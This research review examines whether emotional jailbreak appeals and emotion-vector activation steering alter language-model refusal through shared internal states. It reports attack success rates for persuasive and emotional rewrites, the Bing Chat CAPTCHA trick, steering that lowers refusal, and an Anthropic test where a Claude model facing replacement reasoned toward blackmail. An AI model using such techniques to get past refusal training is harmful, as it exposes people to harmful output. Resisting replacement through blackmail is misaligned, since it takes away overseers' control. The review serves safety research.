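# Emotional appeals as jailbreaks and activation steering: do they work through the same internal states?

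## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that release large language models train them to decline some requests, and people have found many ways around that training. One way, which takes no technical skill, is to attach an emotional reason to the request, such as a deadline, a compliment to the model, a misfortune, or a hint that the model will be to blame if it does not help. A researcher with access to the model's internal numbers can instead leave the prompt unchanged and add a vector associated with some emotion to those numbers while the model runs, which changes the rate of refusal. Both methods involve emotion and change refusal, but whether they work through the same internal states is an empirical question.

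*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) shows the pattern with a harmless request to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to insult the user. The model complied 19% of the time when asked plainly, 50% when the user first praised it, and 28% when a matched prompt praised human beings instead. Time pressure had a larger effect. The model complied 85% of the time when the user said it had only a minute to help, and 13% when the user said it had unlimited time. The matched prompts matter because any friendly chat before a request could change the answer.

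The effect is smaller in newer models but has not vanished. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up on three models that reason before they answer, using requests that safety training targets directly. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% with persuasion, pooled over seven techniques, several of which, such as citing an authority, are not emotional.

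Now suppose the user asks plainly again, but someone adds a vector to the model's internal activations. Outsiders cannot do this to GPT-4o mini because its weights are private, so the evidence comes from other models and other requests. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-8B a standard set of harmful requests, which it refused 86.5% of the time. Adding a vector along an internal direction for emotional arousal lowered the refusal rate to 59.5%, with every prompt unchanged. Adding a vector of the same size in the opposite direction raised it to 93.5%. Does a compliment or a deadline in the prompt change the same thing inside a model as such a vector does?

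### Refusal and jailbreaks

Refusal is a model's trained behaviour of declining requests it treats as harmful. Refusal training happens after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of human writing, and it leaves most of that learning in place. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a substantive harmful answer. The opposite failure is over-refusal, where a model refuses or fails to answer a harmless request.

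In *FreakOut-LLM*, Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) start from an account by Wei and colleagues (2023), who attribute the success of jailbreaks to two weaknesses. The model's training to be capable and helpful can conflict with its training to be safe, and safety training may not cover every kind of input the model can handle. An emotional appeal could exploit the first weakness by strengthening the model's tendency to help, and the second because refusal training may have included few tearful requests. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that emotional arousal makes both weaknesses worse. But neither weakness requires an emotion-like state inside the model, since an appeal that mentions a deadline, for example, might work simply as an argument.

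### Reading and writing a direction

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it carries a vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, and the model uses the result to choose the next token. Editing the residual stream therefore changes what the model does, as *VIAS* (2026) explains. The value of the vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, written h.

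A direction is a line in this space along which a concept varies. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) is careful to call it a hypothesis that refusal, emotion and sentiment have such a simple geometry. The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. For an emotion, the difference of means is

v = (mean of h over texts that express the emotion) − (mean of h over neutral texts)

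Sun and colleagues computed such vectors from short texts that annotators had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed similar vectors for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the average over all emotions as the baseline. Applying the same method to refused and answered requests gives a refusal direction, which is a separate vector from any emotion vector.

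A direction has two uses, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes as classification and control. To read it, a researcher computes a projection, a number for how far an activation lies along the direction:

p = (h − μ) · v / |v|

where μ is a reference point such as the neutral mean and |v| is the length of v. To write to it, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector while the model runs:

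h' = h + αv

Activation steering changes a model's activations while leaving its weights as they were. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) presents the standard method as computing a difference of mean activations, then adding it to the model's activations, multiplied by a number α. The size of α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that two texts expressing fear produce the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 5), and two neutral texts produce (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). The fear vector is the difference between the means, v = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4), and its length is 5. If a plain request has the activation h = (2, 1), its projection onto the fear vector, measured from the neutral mean, is (1 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 0.6. Steering with α = 0.5 moves the activation to (2, 1) + (1.5, 2) = (3.5, 3) and raises the projection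 to 3.1.

Suppose the same request with a plea attached, and no steering, lands at (1.5, 4.5). Its projection is (0.5 × 3 + 3.5 × 4) / 5, which is also 3.1. Measuring only the fear direction can't distinguish the two runs, but they are different points, and the later layers work on the whole point. In a real model, thousands of other dimensions can differ. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), even a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows.

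### Valence, arousal and the four appeals

Psychologists often describe emotion with two numbers, valence (how pleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). Sun and colleagues put both on a scale from −1 to +1, so that terror is strongly negative in valence and high in arousal, while contentment is positive and low. This scheme loses information because anger, sadness and disgust are all unpleasant, and arousal does not fully separate them. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies in which fearful people judged future events pessimistically and angry people judged them optimistically, although both emotions are negative.

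An internal direction is "affect-like" if it behaves like valence, arousal or a particular emotion. Text with certain emotional content shifts the model's activations along the direction, and shifting them along it changes the output in a corresponding way. The term does not imply that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly that what they call "functional emotions" do not imply subjective experience.

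Four kinds of appeal recur in attempts to get past refusal. Appeals to guilt hold the model responsible for the consequences of not helping. Appeals to urgency claim there is no time for anything but an answer. Flattery praises the model, and appeals to sympathy present the user as someone in grief or trouble. The emotions these appeals suggest fall in different parts of the valence–arousal plane. Urgency suggests an unpleasant, high-arousal state, grief an unpleasant state with lower arousal, and flattery a pleasant one. If all four raise compliance, a shift in one direction along valence is unlikely to explain it, at least if the model's internal state matches the emotion in the wording.

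In a well-known early example of an appeal to sympathy, a user in 2023 got Microsoft's Bing Chat to read out a CAPTCHA, a distorted text meant to keep bots out, after presenting it as a memento of a dead relative. Dark Reading's *Bing Chat LLM Tricked Into Circumventing CAPTCHA Filter* reports that the chatbot had refused when shown the CAPTCHA alone. But the user had also pasted the CAPTCHA into a different picture, and the model may have failed to recognise it there, so the example doesn't show whether the story or the new image changed the response.

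Emotional appeals in general create a similar confusion, because an appeal changes both the emotional content of the prompt and the reasons for complying. Research on human decisions distinguishes between integral and incidental feelings. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone enjoying an ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker asks for a donation to a starving child. The feeling that the child's photograph produces is integral to the decision, while the good mood from the weather is incidental but can still affect the donation.

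For prompts, the corresponding distinction is between an emotional appeal, which uses guilt, urgency, flattery or sympathy as a reason to comply, and incidental emotion, which is emotional content unrelated to the request. Kuznetsov and colleagues tested incidental emotion. They put a first-person story, such as one about a hurricane or a road collision, in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) and then sent the harmful request without a plea. If such a story changes whether the model refuses, the cause cannot be an argument for complying, because the story contains none. If only appeals have this effect, most of it may come from the argument.

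Some prompts are borderline. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) placed a first-person statement of distress before otherwise unchanged requests. A reader could easily infer urgency from such a statement, though it is not quite an argument for answering.

### Three claims

"Emotional prompts and emotion vectors work the same way" runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

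- The shift claim: emotional prompts move a model's activations along an affect-like direction.
- The steering claim: moving activations along that direction, with the prompt unchanged, changes refusal.
- The reversal claim: if the emotional prompt stays and the shift is undone, the prompt loses its effect on refusal.

Only the reversal claim is about mediation, meaning that the prompt produces its effect through the internal state. Sun and colleagues have evidence for the other two claims. Emotional prefixes moved their models' activations along the valence and arousal axes, and steering along those axes changed refusal. They take this to suggest a shared pathway, and it does, but both findings could be true without one.

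The notation of Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, makes the gap visible. Let t be 0 for the plain prompt and 1 for the emotional one. Let M(0) and M(1) be the internal states that the two prompts produce, and let Y(t, m) be the outcome, 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, when the prompt is t and the state is m. The prompt's whole effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), and it splits into two parts:

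through the state: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

by any other route: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Both parts contain Y(1, M(0)), the outcome when the model receives the emotional prompt but has the internal state that the plain prompt would have produced. Measuring the shift means comparing M(1) with M(0), and steering a plain request shows how Y(0, m) varies with m, but neither experiment produces Y(1, M(0)).

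A deadline might raise the arousal reading slightly while the model complies for another reason, perhaps because deadlines make a request look like ordinary office work. A much larger artificial push along arousal might also produce compliance. The shift and steering claims would then both be true, but cancelling the shift would not affect compliance. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that an intervention on model internals that changes the output is sufficient to change it, but may not be necessary or the only way to do so.

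Averages can mislead even when the prompt affects compliance only through the state. The lecture slides *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) give a case where a treatment raises the intermediate state by 0.2 on average, the state raises the outcome by 0.2 on average, and the effect through the state is −0.2. Ten requests can produce these numbers. On three of them, the emotional prompt switches the state on, and the state causes refusal. On one, the prompt switches the state off, and the state would have caused refusal. On the other six, the state causes compliance, but the prompt does not change the state. The prompt therefore raises the state by (3 − 1)/10 and the state raises compliance by (6 − 4)/10, both 0.2. Yet the prompt, acting through the state, loses three compliances and gains one, a net effect of −0.2. Steering all ten requests would raise compliance on average, so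 it would not reveal this loss.

Researchers cannot observe Y(1, M(0)) in human subjects, because a person cannot receive a treatment and also be in the state that its absence would have produced. With a language model, a researcher can record the projection under the plain prompt, then run the emotional prompt with its projection set to that value. It is still difficult to ensure that the manipulation affects the outcome only through the state it targets, a problem Imai and colleagues also raise for human subjects. A crude edit can damage the model's processing in other ways, so a convincing reversal needs control edits of equal size along random directions.

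Miao and colleagues come closest to this design, but they studied over-refusal. Statements of distress raised the share of harmless requests that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B left unanswered from 5.7% to 22.9%. Subtracting the average activation shift caused by distress lowered it to 18.8%, so most of the effect remained. Two random controls left it at 21.4% and 22.9%. The subtracted vector also lay among features tied to refusal rather than along an emotion direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether an affect-like state contributed to the effect.

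## How far emotional context changes what models refuse

A stressful story in the system prompt makes some models slightly more likely to answer harmful requests, even when the story has nothing to do with the request. Kuznetsov and colleagues measured this by sending ten models the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and changing only the system prompt. Researchers who put the emotion into the request itself report much larger effects, but in many of their experiments the request changes along with the emotion, or the attacker gets dozens of attempts.

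### Stress in the background

Other researchers had adapted the stories, which are about 200 tokens long, from clinical training materials. Five describe stressful events: a combat ambush, a desert patrol, a hurricane, a home invasion and a highway collision. Six describe calm scenes such as a beach or a mountain retreat. The two neutral texts are about a vacuum cleaner and a legislature with two chambers. Each model also received every request with no system prompt. A separate classifier received the request and the answer, without the story, and counted only unambiguous harmful compliance.

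| Text in the system prompt | Harmful answers | Requests sent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 5,200 | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 164 | 10,400 | 1.58% |
| Relaxation | 501 | 31,200 | 1.61% |
| Stress | 679 | 26,000 | 2.61% |

Kuznetsov and colleagues summarise the difference between stress and neutral text as an odds ratio of 1.67. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not:

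stress: 679 / (26,000 − 679) = 679 / 25,321 = 0.0268

neutral: 164 / (10,400 − 164) = 164 / 10,236 = 0.0160

odds ratio: 0.0268 / 0.0160 = 1.67

The rate of harmful answers rose by 1.03 percentage points, or about one extra harmful answer per 97 requests. The odds ratio makes the increase look larger because harmful answers were rare to begin with. Compared with using no system prompt, the increase was 0.80 points.

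Like the stress stories, the calm stories are vivid, personal and out of place in a system prompt, but attack success was about the same with them as with the neutral texts (p = 0.84). An odd story alone therefore doesn't explain the stress result. However, the stress stories differ from the calm ones in both valence and arousal, and the experiment had no exciting or mournful texts to separate the two effects.

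The effect varied a lot between models. The rate for Qwen3-8B tripled, from 1.25% to 3.77%. Llama 3.1-8B had a similar rise of 2.25 points, but it started at 6.44%, so its odds ratio was only 1.38. Mistral Medium 3.1, Cohere's Command R7B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash also showed significant rises, of between 0.88 and 1.40 points. The other five models showed no significant rise, including Microsoft's Phi-4 (−0.04 points), GPT-5-mini (+0.08) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (+0.23).

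The experiment had little power to detect an effect in those last three models. The published percentages for Claude Haiku 4.5 imply 11 harmful answers in 2,600 under stress and 2 in 1,040 under neutral text. The odds ratio is 2.21, slightly higher than the significant 2.17 for Gemini 3 Flash, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 9.96, so stress might have halved this model's rate of harmful answers or raised it nearly tenfold. The rate was below half a percent in both conditions. None of the ten models is at today's frontier, so the result may not carry over to current systems.

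### How solid is a one-point difference?

Kuznetsov and colleagues checked the result with logistic regressions, which estimate how much each factor changes the odds of a harmful answer when the other factors stay fixed. The regressions cover only the five open-weight models but add longer versions of many of the stories, for a total of 59,800 answers. With the answering model accounted for, the odds of a harmful answer were 1.37 times as high with a stressful text as with no system prompt (interval 1.07 to 1.75). Neutral and relaxing texts did not differ significantly from no system prompt. Text length made no detectable difference, though there was no long neutral text to compare with the long stressful ones.

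The regressions treat every answer as an independent observation, but the same 520 requests recur under every story, and many are near-copies of each other. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench entries are near-identical to another entry at a strict similarity threshold, and that only about 11% are unique at a looser one. A model that answers one request will probably answer its near-copy too, so the true uncertainty in the main odds ratio is wider than the published interval of 1.41 to 1.99.

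Another weakness is that the neutral condition has only two texts, so a quirk in either could skew the comparison. Counting each text as a single observation is one way around both problems. On the open-weight models, the five short stress texts had attack success rates between 3.23% and 4.19%, while the eight short relaxation and neutral texts had rates between 1.96% and 2.73%. If the labels were unrelated to the rates, the five stress texts would rank highest in only one of 1,287 possible arrangements. The relaxation texts make this finding convincing, because with only the two neutral texts for comparison, even a perfect separation would occur by chance once in 21.

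It is less clear that stress causes the effect. A story about an ambush also introduces violence, which might make a violent request seem to fit the context. But the short versions of the hurricane and collision stories, which involve no attacker, still produced rates of 3.77% and 3.69%, higher than any calm text. The cause could still be danger of any kind, or the gap in refusal training that Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest.

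### What the questionnaires measure

To see whether the stories had induced something like a psychological state, Kuznetsov and colleagues gave the five open-weight models questionnaires that clinicians use for anxiety, depression, stress and resilience. They computed each score from the probabilities a model assigned to the possible replies, from "never" to "always", rather than from written answers. Across 22 texts, counting short and long versions separately, scores on every questionnaire correlated with attack success at an absolute value of 0.70 or more, with depression the highest at 0.755.

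They take this as a sign of a consistent mechanism. But a correlation of this size can arise because the texts form two clusters, with stressful texts high on both measures and the rest low on both. If distress drove the failures, the more distressing of the stressful texts should also produce more failures. Calculated from the results for the ten stress texts alone, however, the correlation between the depression score and attack success is −0.12. For the questionnaire on momentary anxiety, it is about −0.78, the opposite of the predicted direction. The longer version of one military story had the highest depression and anxiety scores of any text but the lowest attack success of any stress text, 2.85%.

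So the questionnaires show little more than which stories are stressful and which are calm, and a reader could tell that from the stories alone. They also measure the model's output. A model that has just processed a story about an ambush may give "always" a higher probability after a question about fear because the word fits the story. Testing the shift claim requires measuring activations, which this study did not do.

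Emotional stories have almost no effect on some other decisions. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested decisions in which models had to apply rules, comparing emotional narratives with neutral controls within 10% of their length. The effect was 0.003 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions. The stress effect on refusal is about 0.07 on the same measure, which is still small, although Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that h compresses differences between rare events.

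### Emotional wording in the request

The stress stories gave no reason to comply. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) instead puts the emotion in the request, as an actual appeal would. Panda and Rai took 512 harmful requests from three collections and expressed each in eleven styles, including fearful, compassionate, flattering and angry. They used fixed templates to add a sentence or two of emotional language around the unchanged request, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write freer versions. Sixteen models then answered, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

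The headline result is a rise of up to 57 percentage points in attack success on HarmBench requests. Llama 3.2-3B went from 7.0% with the original wording to 64.5% with the rewritten versions, and GPT-4o mini went from 9.0% to 28.0%. These figures appear to count a success if any of the eleven styles worked, which gives the emotional condition eleven attempts per request and the original wording only one. If each style succeeded independently on 5% of requests, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%, even though no single style was effective. Real attempts on the same request are not independent, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could still be large.

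The rates for single styles are far lower.

| Style | HarmBench | MultiJail | JailbreakHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8% | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Fearful | 13.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| Compassionate | 12.2% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Sad | 9.8% | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| Polite | 7.8% | 4.4% | 11.7% |
| Flattering | 7.3% | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Pleading | 4.7% | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Angry | 4.4% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Threatening | 2.8% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
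| Scolding | 2.7% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

For comparison, the sixteen models' average attack success rates with the original wording are 10.4% on HarmBench, 4.9% on MultiJail and 32.1% on JailbreakHub. If the two sets of figures use the same denominators, fearful wording added about three points on HarmBench, most styles reduced success there, and every style reduced it on JailbreakHub. Panda and Rai report that fearful wording obtained harmful answers to 9.7% of HarmBench requests where the original wording had failed. But a new wording can also fail where the original succeeded, so whether fear helps an attacker on average depends on the net change.

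The ranking of styles is more informative than the totals. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, yet fearful wording succeeded three times as often as angry wording on HarmBench. Compassion, which is pleasant, came close to fear. Neither valence nor arousal in the wording predicts this order. Curiosity did best of all on HarmBench, though it is hardly an emotional appeal. The successful styles all seem to make the user look harmless, and a model could respond to that as information about the user, with no emotion-like state involved. Pleading did poorly, which seems at odds with the strong effect of time pressure that Meincke and colleagues found on GPT-4o mini, although a plea for help need not include a deadline.

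The templates kept each request word for word, but GPT-4.1's rewrites did not always preserve its meaning, despite an instruction to do so. In one published example, a first-person demand for several methods of causing harm became a milder question. The fearful version is about how a hypothetical other person might do it, and the curious version is about how it would be possible. The rewrites were also the more successful attacks in most cases. On HarmBench, attacks on Llama 3.3-70B succeeded 10.5% of the time with the original wording, 23.5% with templates and 63.0% with rewrites. Some of the increase from templates to rewrites may come from more natural language, and some from the changes to the requests.

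Panda and Rai tried to isolate the effect of style by having GPT-4.1 restate the emotional versions in neutral language. Attack success fell sharply, which they present as causal evidence that style was responsible. But removing only the style should have returned the rate to roughly its original level. On JailbreakHub, attacks on Llama 3.1-8B succeeded 49.4% of the time with the original wording, 60.9% with emotional rewrites and 7.0% after neutral restatement. The restatement must have removed something else too, perhaps wording in the original prompts that disguised the request. The template results are therefore the better evidence about emotional language, though they share the problem of the eleven attempts.

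### Older attack rates and the number of attempts

In an earlier paper, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) attacked models with ordinary persuasion. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science and trained a model to rewrite harmful requests with each one. They reported attack success of at least 92% on Llama 2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a figure that later papers often cite. Each trial went through the 40 techniques until one succeeded, and each request got up to ten trials, so a request counted as a success if any of up to 400 prompts worked. With three trials, the same method succeeded on none of the requests to Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2.

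Zeng and colleagues class only three of the 40 techniques as emotional: positive appeals, negative appeals and storytelling. They put compliments and time pressure in other groups. In a scan of GPT-3.5 that tested techniques separately, logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective, while threats did worse. Negative emotional appeals worked better for requests about political campaigning than for requests about the unauthorised practice of law. Here too, the rewriting could soften a request. One published negative appeal dwells on the suffering that a weapon causes, then asks only for a high-level description.

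Recent models resist a single persuasive rewrite much better than older ones, but not uniformly. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used an attacking model to rewrite each of 7,826 harmful requests once, with no chance to learn from refusals. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. The attack worked on 3.00% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% to Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% to its successor, Fable 5.1. A newer and possibly stronger attacking model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. The rewrites used various kinds of persuasion, including appeals to authority and hypothetical scenarios, so it is unknown how much emotion contributed.

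### Emotional prompts and accuracy

Before researchers studied how emotion affects refusal, they claimed that emotional prompts made models better at ordinary tasks. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a method they called EmotionPrompt, which appends one of eleven sentences to a task, such as a remark that it matters for the user's career. They reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on another, BIG-Bench, but their own averages show a much smaller gain. The mean BIG-Bench score across six models was 10.16 without an emotional sentence and 10.61 when averaged over all eleven. It reached 11.92 only when they picked the best sentence for each task after seeing the results.

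*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) criticised this selection and calculated an average relative gain of 2.58% across all the benchmarks. Its own attempt to repeat the experiment found no significant improvement.

A larger test on five frontier models from 2026 also failed to reproduce the gain. In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues ran 28,000 trials on four reasoning benchmarks, asking each question with positive, negative and neutral framings. They tested two opposing predictions, that praise would lower accuracy by encouraging sycophancy and that threats would lower it through something like stress. Neither prediction held, as accuracy under positive and negative framing differed by 0.04 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to +0.42). Both framings scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below the neutral baseline of 88.9%, but this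 gap was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. A further comparison with irrelevant, unemotional text suggested that distraction could explain the gap.

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on three open-weight models and six benchmarks. Adding a first-person sentence that expressed happiness, anger or another emotion usually changed accuracy very little, and stronger wording changed it only slightly more. Results varied more on questions about social situations. Refusal is arguably closer to those questions than to arithmetic, because it depends partly on who seems to be asking and why. A null result on mathematics therefore does not rule out an effect on refusal.

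Emotional context can also increase refusals. Miao and colleagues found that distress made models refuse harmless requests more often. The accuracy studies raise the possibility that emotional text merely distracts a model from whatever it is doing, including refusing. But distraction does not easily explain the effect of the background stories, because relaxing stories of similar length should have been distracting too, and they left attack success unchanged.

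## How language models represent emotions, and whose emotion a prompt activates

Testing whether a stressful story or an emotional appeal shifts a model's internal state requires a way to read emotion from the model's activations. The most detailed attempt so far is Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a vector for each emotion and examined when it was active.

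### From stories to vectors

They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with each emotion. The stories covered 100 everyday topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's fence, with 12 stories per topic for each emotion, or 205,200 in total. The model was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue, bodily sensations and circumstances. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, documents the original settings and repeats the procedure on one of Google's Gemma models.

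The calculation has four steps:

1. For each story, average the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, which gives a mean activation m for that emotion.
3. Subtract the mean over all 171 emotions, which gives v = m − (mean over all emotions).
4. Remove from v whatever lies along the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

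The third step removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction in Claude's style. It also removes most of the influence of topic, because every topic appears equally often under every emotion. The fear vector therefore represents how fear differs from other emotions rather than from neutral text.

The fourth step uses principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Sofroniew and colleagues applied it to activations from neutral dialogues between a person and an AI, and kept enough components u₁, u₂, … to account for half of the variation. The cleaned vector is

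v' = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − (v · u₂)u₂ − …

where each u has length 1. If v is (3, 4) and neutral text varies mainly along (1, 0), for example, the cleaned vector is (0, 4). In Gemma, this step removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors.

### Checking that the vectors track meaning

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors on a large collection of other documents and found that each was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. They also calculated which words each vector makes the model more likely to produce. For the guilt vector, the top five were "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed".

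A vector could pass both checks by responding to emotional vocabulary, so another test kept the wording almost constant and changed only a number. In each prompt, a user said they had taken a certain dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) and asked for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the reading on the "afraid" vector just before the reply went up and the reading on the "calm" vector went down. The tone of the message stayed the same, so the change can't come from the user sounding more frightened. The model has to combine the number with knowledge about the drug.

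When choosing between two activities from a list of 64, the model also tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with the emotion vectors shifted its preferences.

### Valence, arousal and what they leave out

Principal component analysis can also show how the 171 emotion vectors differ. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first component runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and accounts for about 27% of the variation. It correlates with human ratings of valence at 0.81 across the 45 emotions that also appear in a 1977 rating study. The second component accounts for about 14% of the variation and correlates with human ratings of arousal at 0.66. In some layers, arousal lies partly on the third component.

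The first two components leave nearly 60% of the variation unexplained, so two emotions can have similar valence and arousal but quite different vectors. Hollowell sorted Gemma's vectors into ten groups by similarity, which put "guilty" with "ashamed" and "remorseful", "desperate" with "depressed" and "trapped", "proud" with "joyful", and "sympathetic" with "kind" and "loving". These are roughly the emotions associated with guilt appeals, urgency, flattery and appeals to sympathy. The boundaries between groups shifted considerably with different random starting points, but the grouping suggests that the four appeals are unlikely to share a single emotion vector.

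### The user's emotion and the reply's emotion

A desperate message could activate the "desperate" vector because the model is representing the user's desperation or because it is preparing a desperate reply. Sofroniew and colleagues separated the two by comparing the vector's activation at the last token of the user's message with its activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

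The emotion reading at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with the reading just before the reply. The reading just before the reply better predicted the emotion in the reply itself, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the reading at the end of the user's message.

The user's emotion is therefore quite relevant to the reply, and the separation may be weaker than the correlation of 0.11 suggests. If all three correlations came from the same set of readings, readings from the two positions together would predict the reply's emotion almost perfectly. That is implausible, so the 0.11 was probably calculated differently from the other two.

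Activation of the "loving" vector rose between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, whatever emotion the user expressed. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, for example, the vector became active before and during a sympathetic answer. One would expect this from a model trained to be a considerate assistant, since a considerate person usually responds to a desperate message with concern rather than desperation.

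The wording of an emotional appeal therefore may not show which emotion is active when the model replies. A desperate message can activate the "desperate" vector throughout, while the model starts its reply with high "loving" activation and low "desperate" activation. If the model then complies instead of refusing, desperation in the reply can't be the reason, although concern for the user might be.

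A user who tries to induce guilt by blaming the model for the consequences of a refusal expresses reproach, anger or fear rather than guilt. The "guilty" vector might become active because the message is about blame, but this would not show that the model is about to write as a guilty person would. It could equally respond with calm sympathy or disagree. Similarly, a user who flatters the model expresses admiration, while the corresponding emotion in the recipient would be pride.

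An unpleasant emotion can become active during the model's reply when the situation concerns the model itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found material for blackmail. The "desperate" vector was active first while the model read other people's desperate emails, and again during its own response as it reasoned that only seven minutes remained. An ordinary urgency appeal puts the user, not the model, under time pressure, so it may not have the same effect.

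Harmful requests can also change which emotion vectors are active as the model responds. When a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, lower-income people who spent heavily, the "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning. A harmful request with a sad story attached might therefore raise both the "angry" and "loving" vectors, neither of which would match the sadness in the prompt. Anyone claiming that an emotional appeal shifts the model's internal state has to specify where in the conversation the shift occurs, because an average over the whole prompt would mostly measure the user's emotion.

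### Readings at a position, not a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as "local", meaning that they represent the emotion most relevant to the text the model is processing or about to produce, rather than a mood that builds up over a conversation. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the vectors temporarily represent the character's fear, and may return to the emotion of Claude's own reply when the story ends. The same vector can be active for a character, a user or the assistant, so a high reading does not show whose emotion it represents.

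Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a longer-lasting state by training a classifier to identify a character's chronic emotion. Hollowell recounts that the classifier failed their checks. The passages it scored highest contained little recognisable emotion, and its scores on ordinary documents were very low. This result doesn't rule out a lasting state in some other form, such as a combination of several directions.

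Emotional text can still affect later text even if the model has no lasting mood, because a transformer stores intermediate results for every token and later positions can draw on them through attention. A stress story in the system prompt could therefore affect refusal even if the "afraid" reading had returned to normal by the time the harmful request arrived. Measuring activations only during the story would miss this effect, because the reading at the start of the reply is the one that matters for refusal.

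*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) trained a classifier to predict the emotion of a user's message from activations inside the reply, using versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B. Accuracy declined over the first 400 tokens of the reply, but more slowly for anger and fear than for joy and surprise. The paper's proposed explanation is that an assistant keeps up a calming or sympathetic tone for longer after a negative message. A classifier can infer that a user was afraid from a reassuring reply, so the result does not show that a state of fear persists through the reply.

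### Replications in other models

Anthropic released neither its code nor its stories, so other researchers had to rebuild the method from its description. Hollowell generated 205,200 new stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied two smaller models with assistant training, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model processed one set of stories written by Apertus and another written by Gemma, with only nine stories per emotion in each set.

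| Model | First component and human valence | Second component and human arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.72–0.76 | 0.17–0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79–0.83 | 0.21–0.41 |

The ranges for the last two models cover the two sets of stories. They are somewhat inflated because they use the layer with the highest correlation, while the first two rows use one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

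The finding that models represent valence replicates well. Finding valence in a base model also supports Anthropic's conclusion that emotion vectors originate in pretraining, when the model learns from human text. Later training changes how active the vectors are. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made the vectors for emotions such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and those for intense emotions such as "exasperated" less active.

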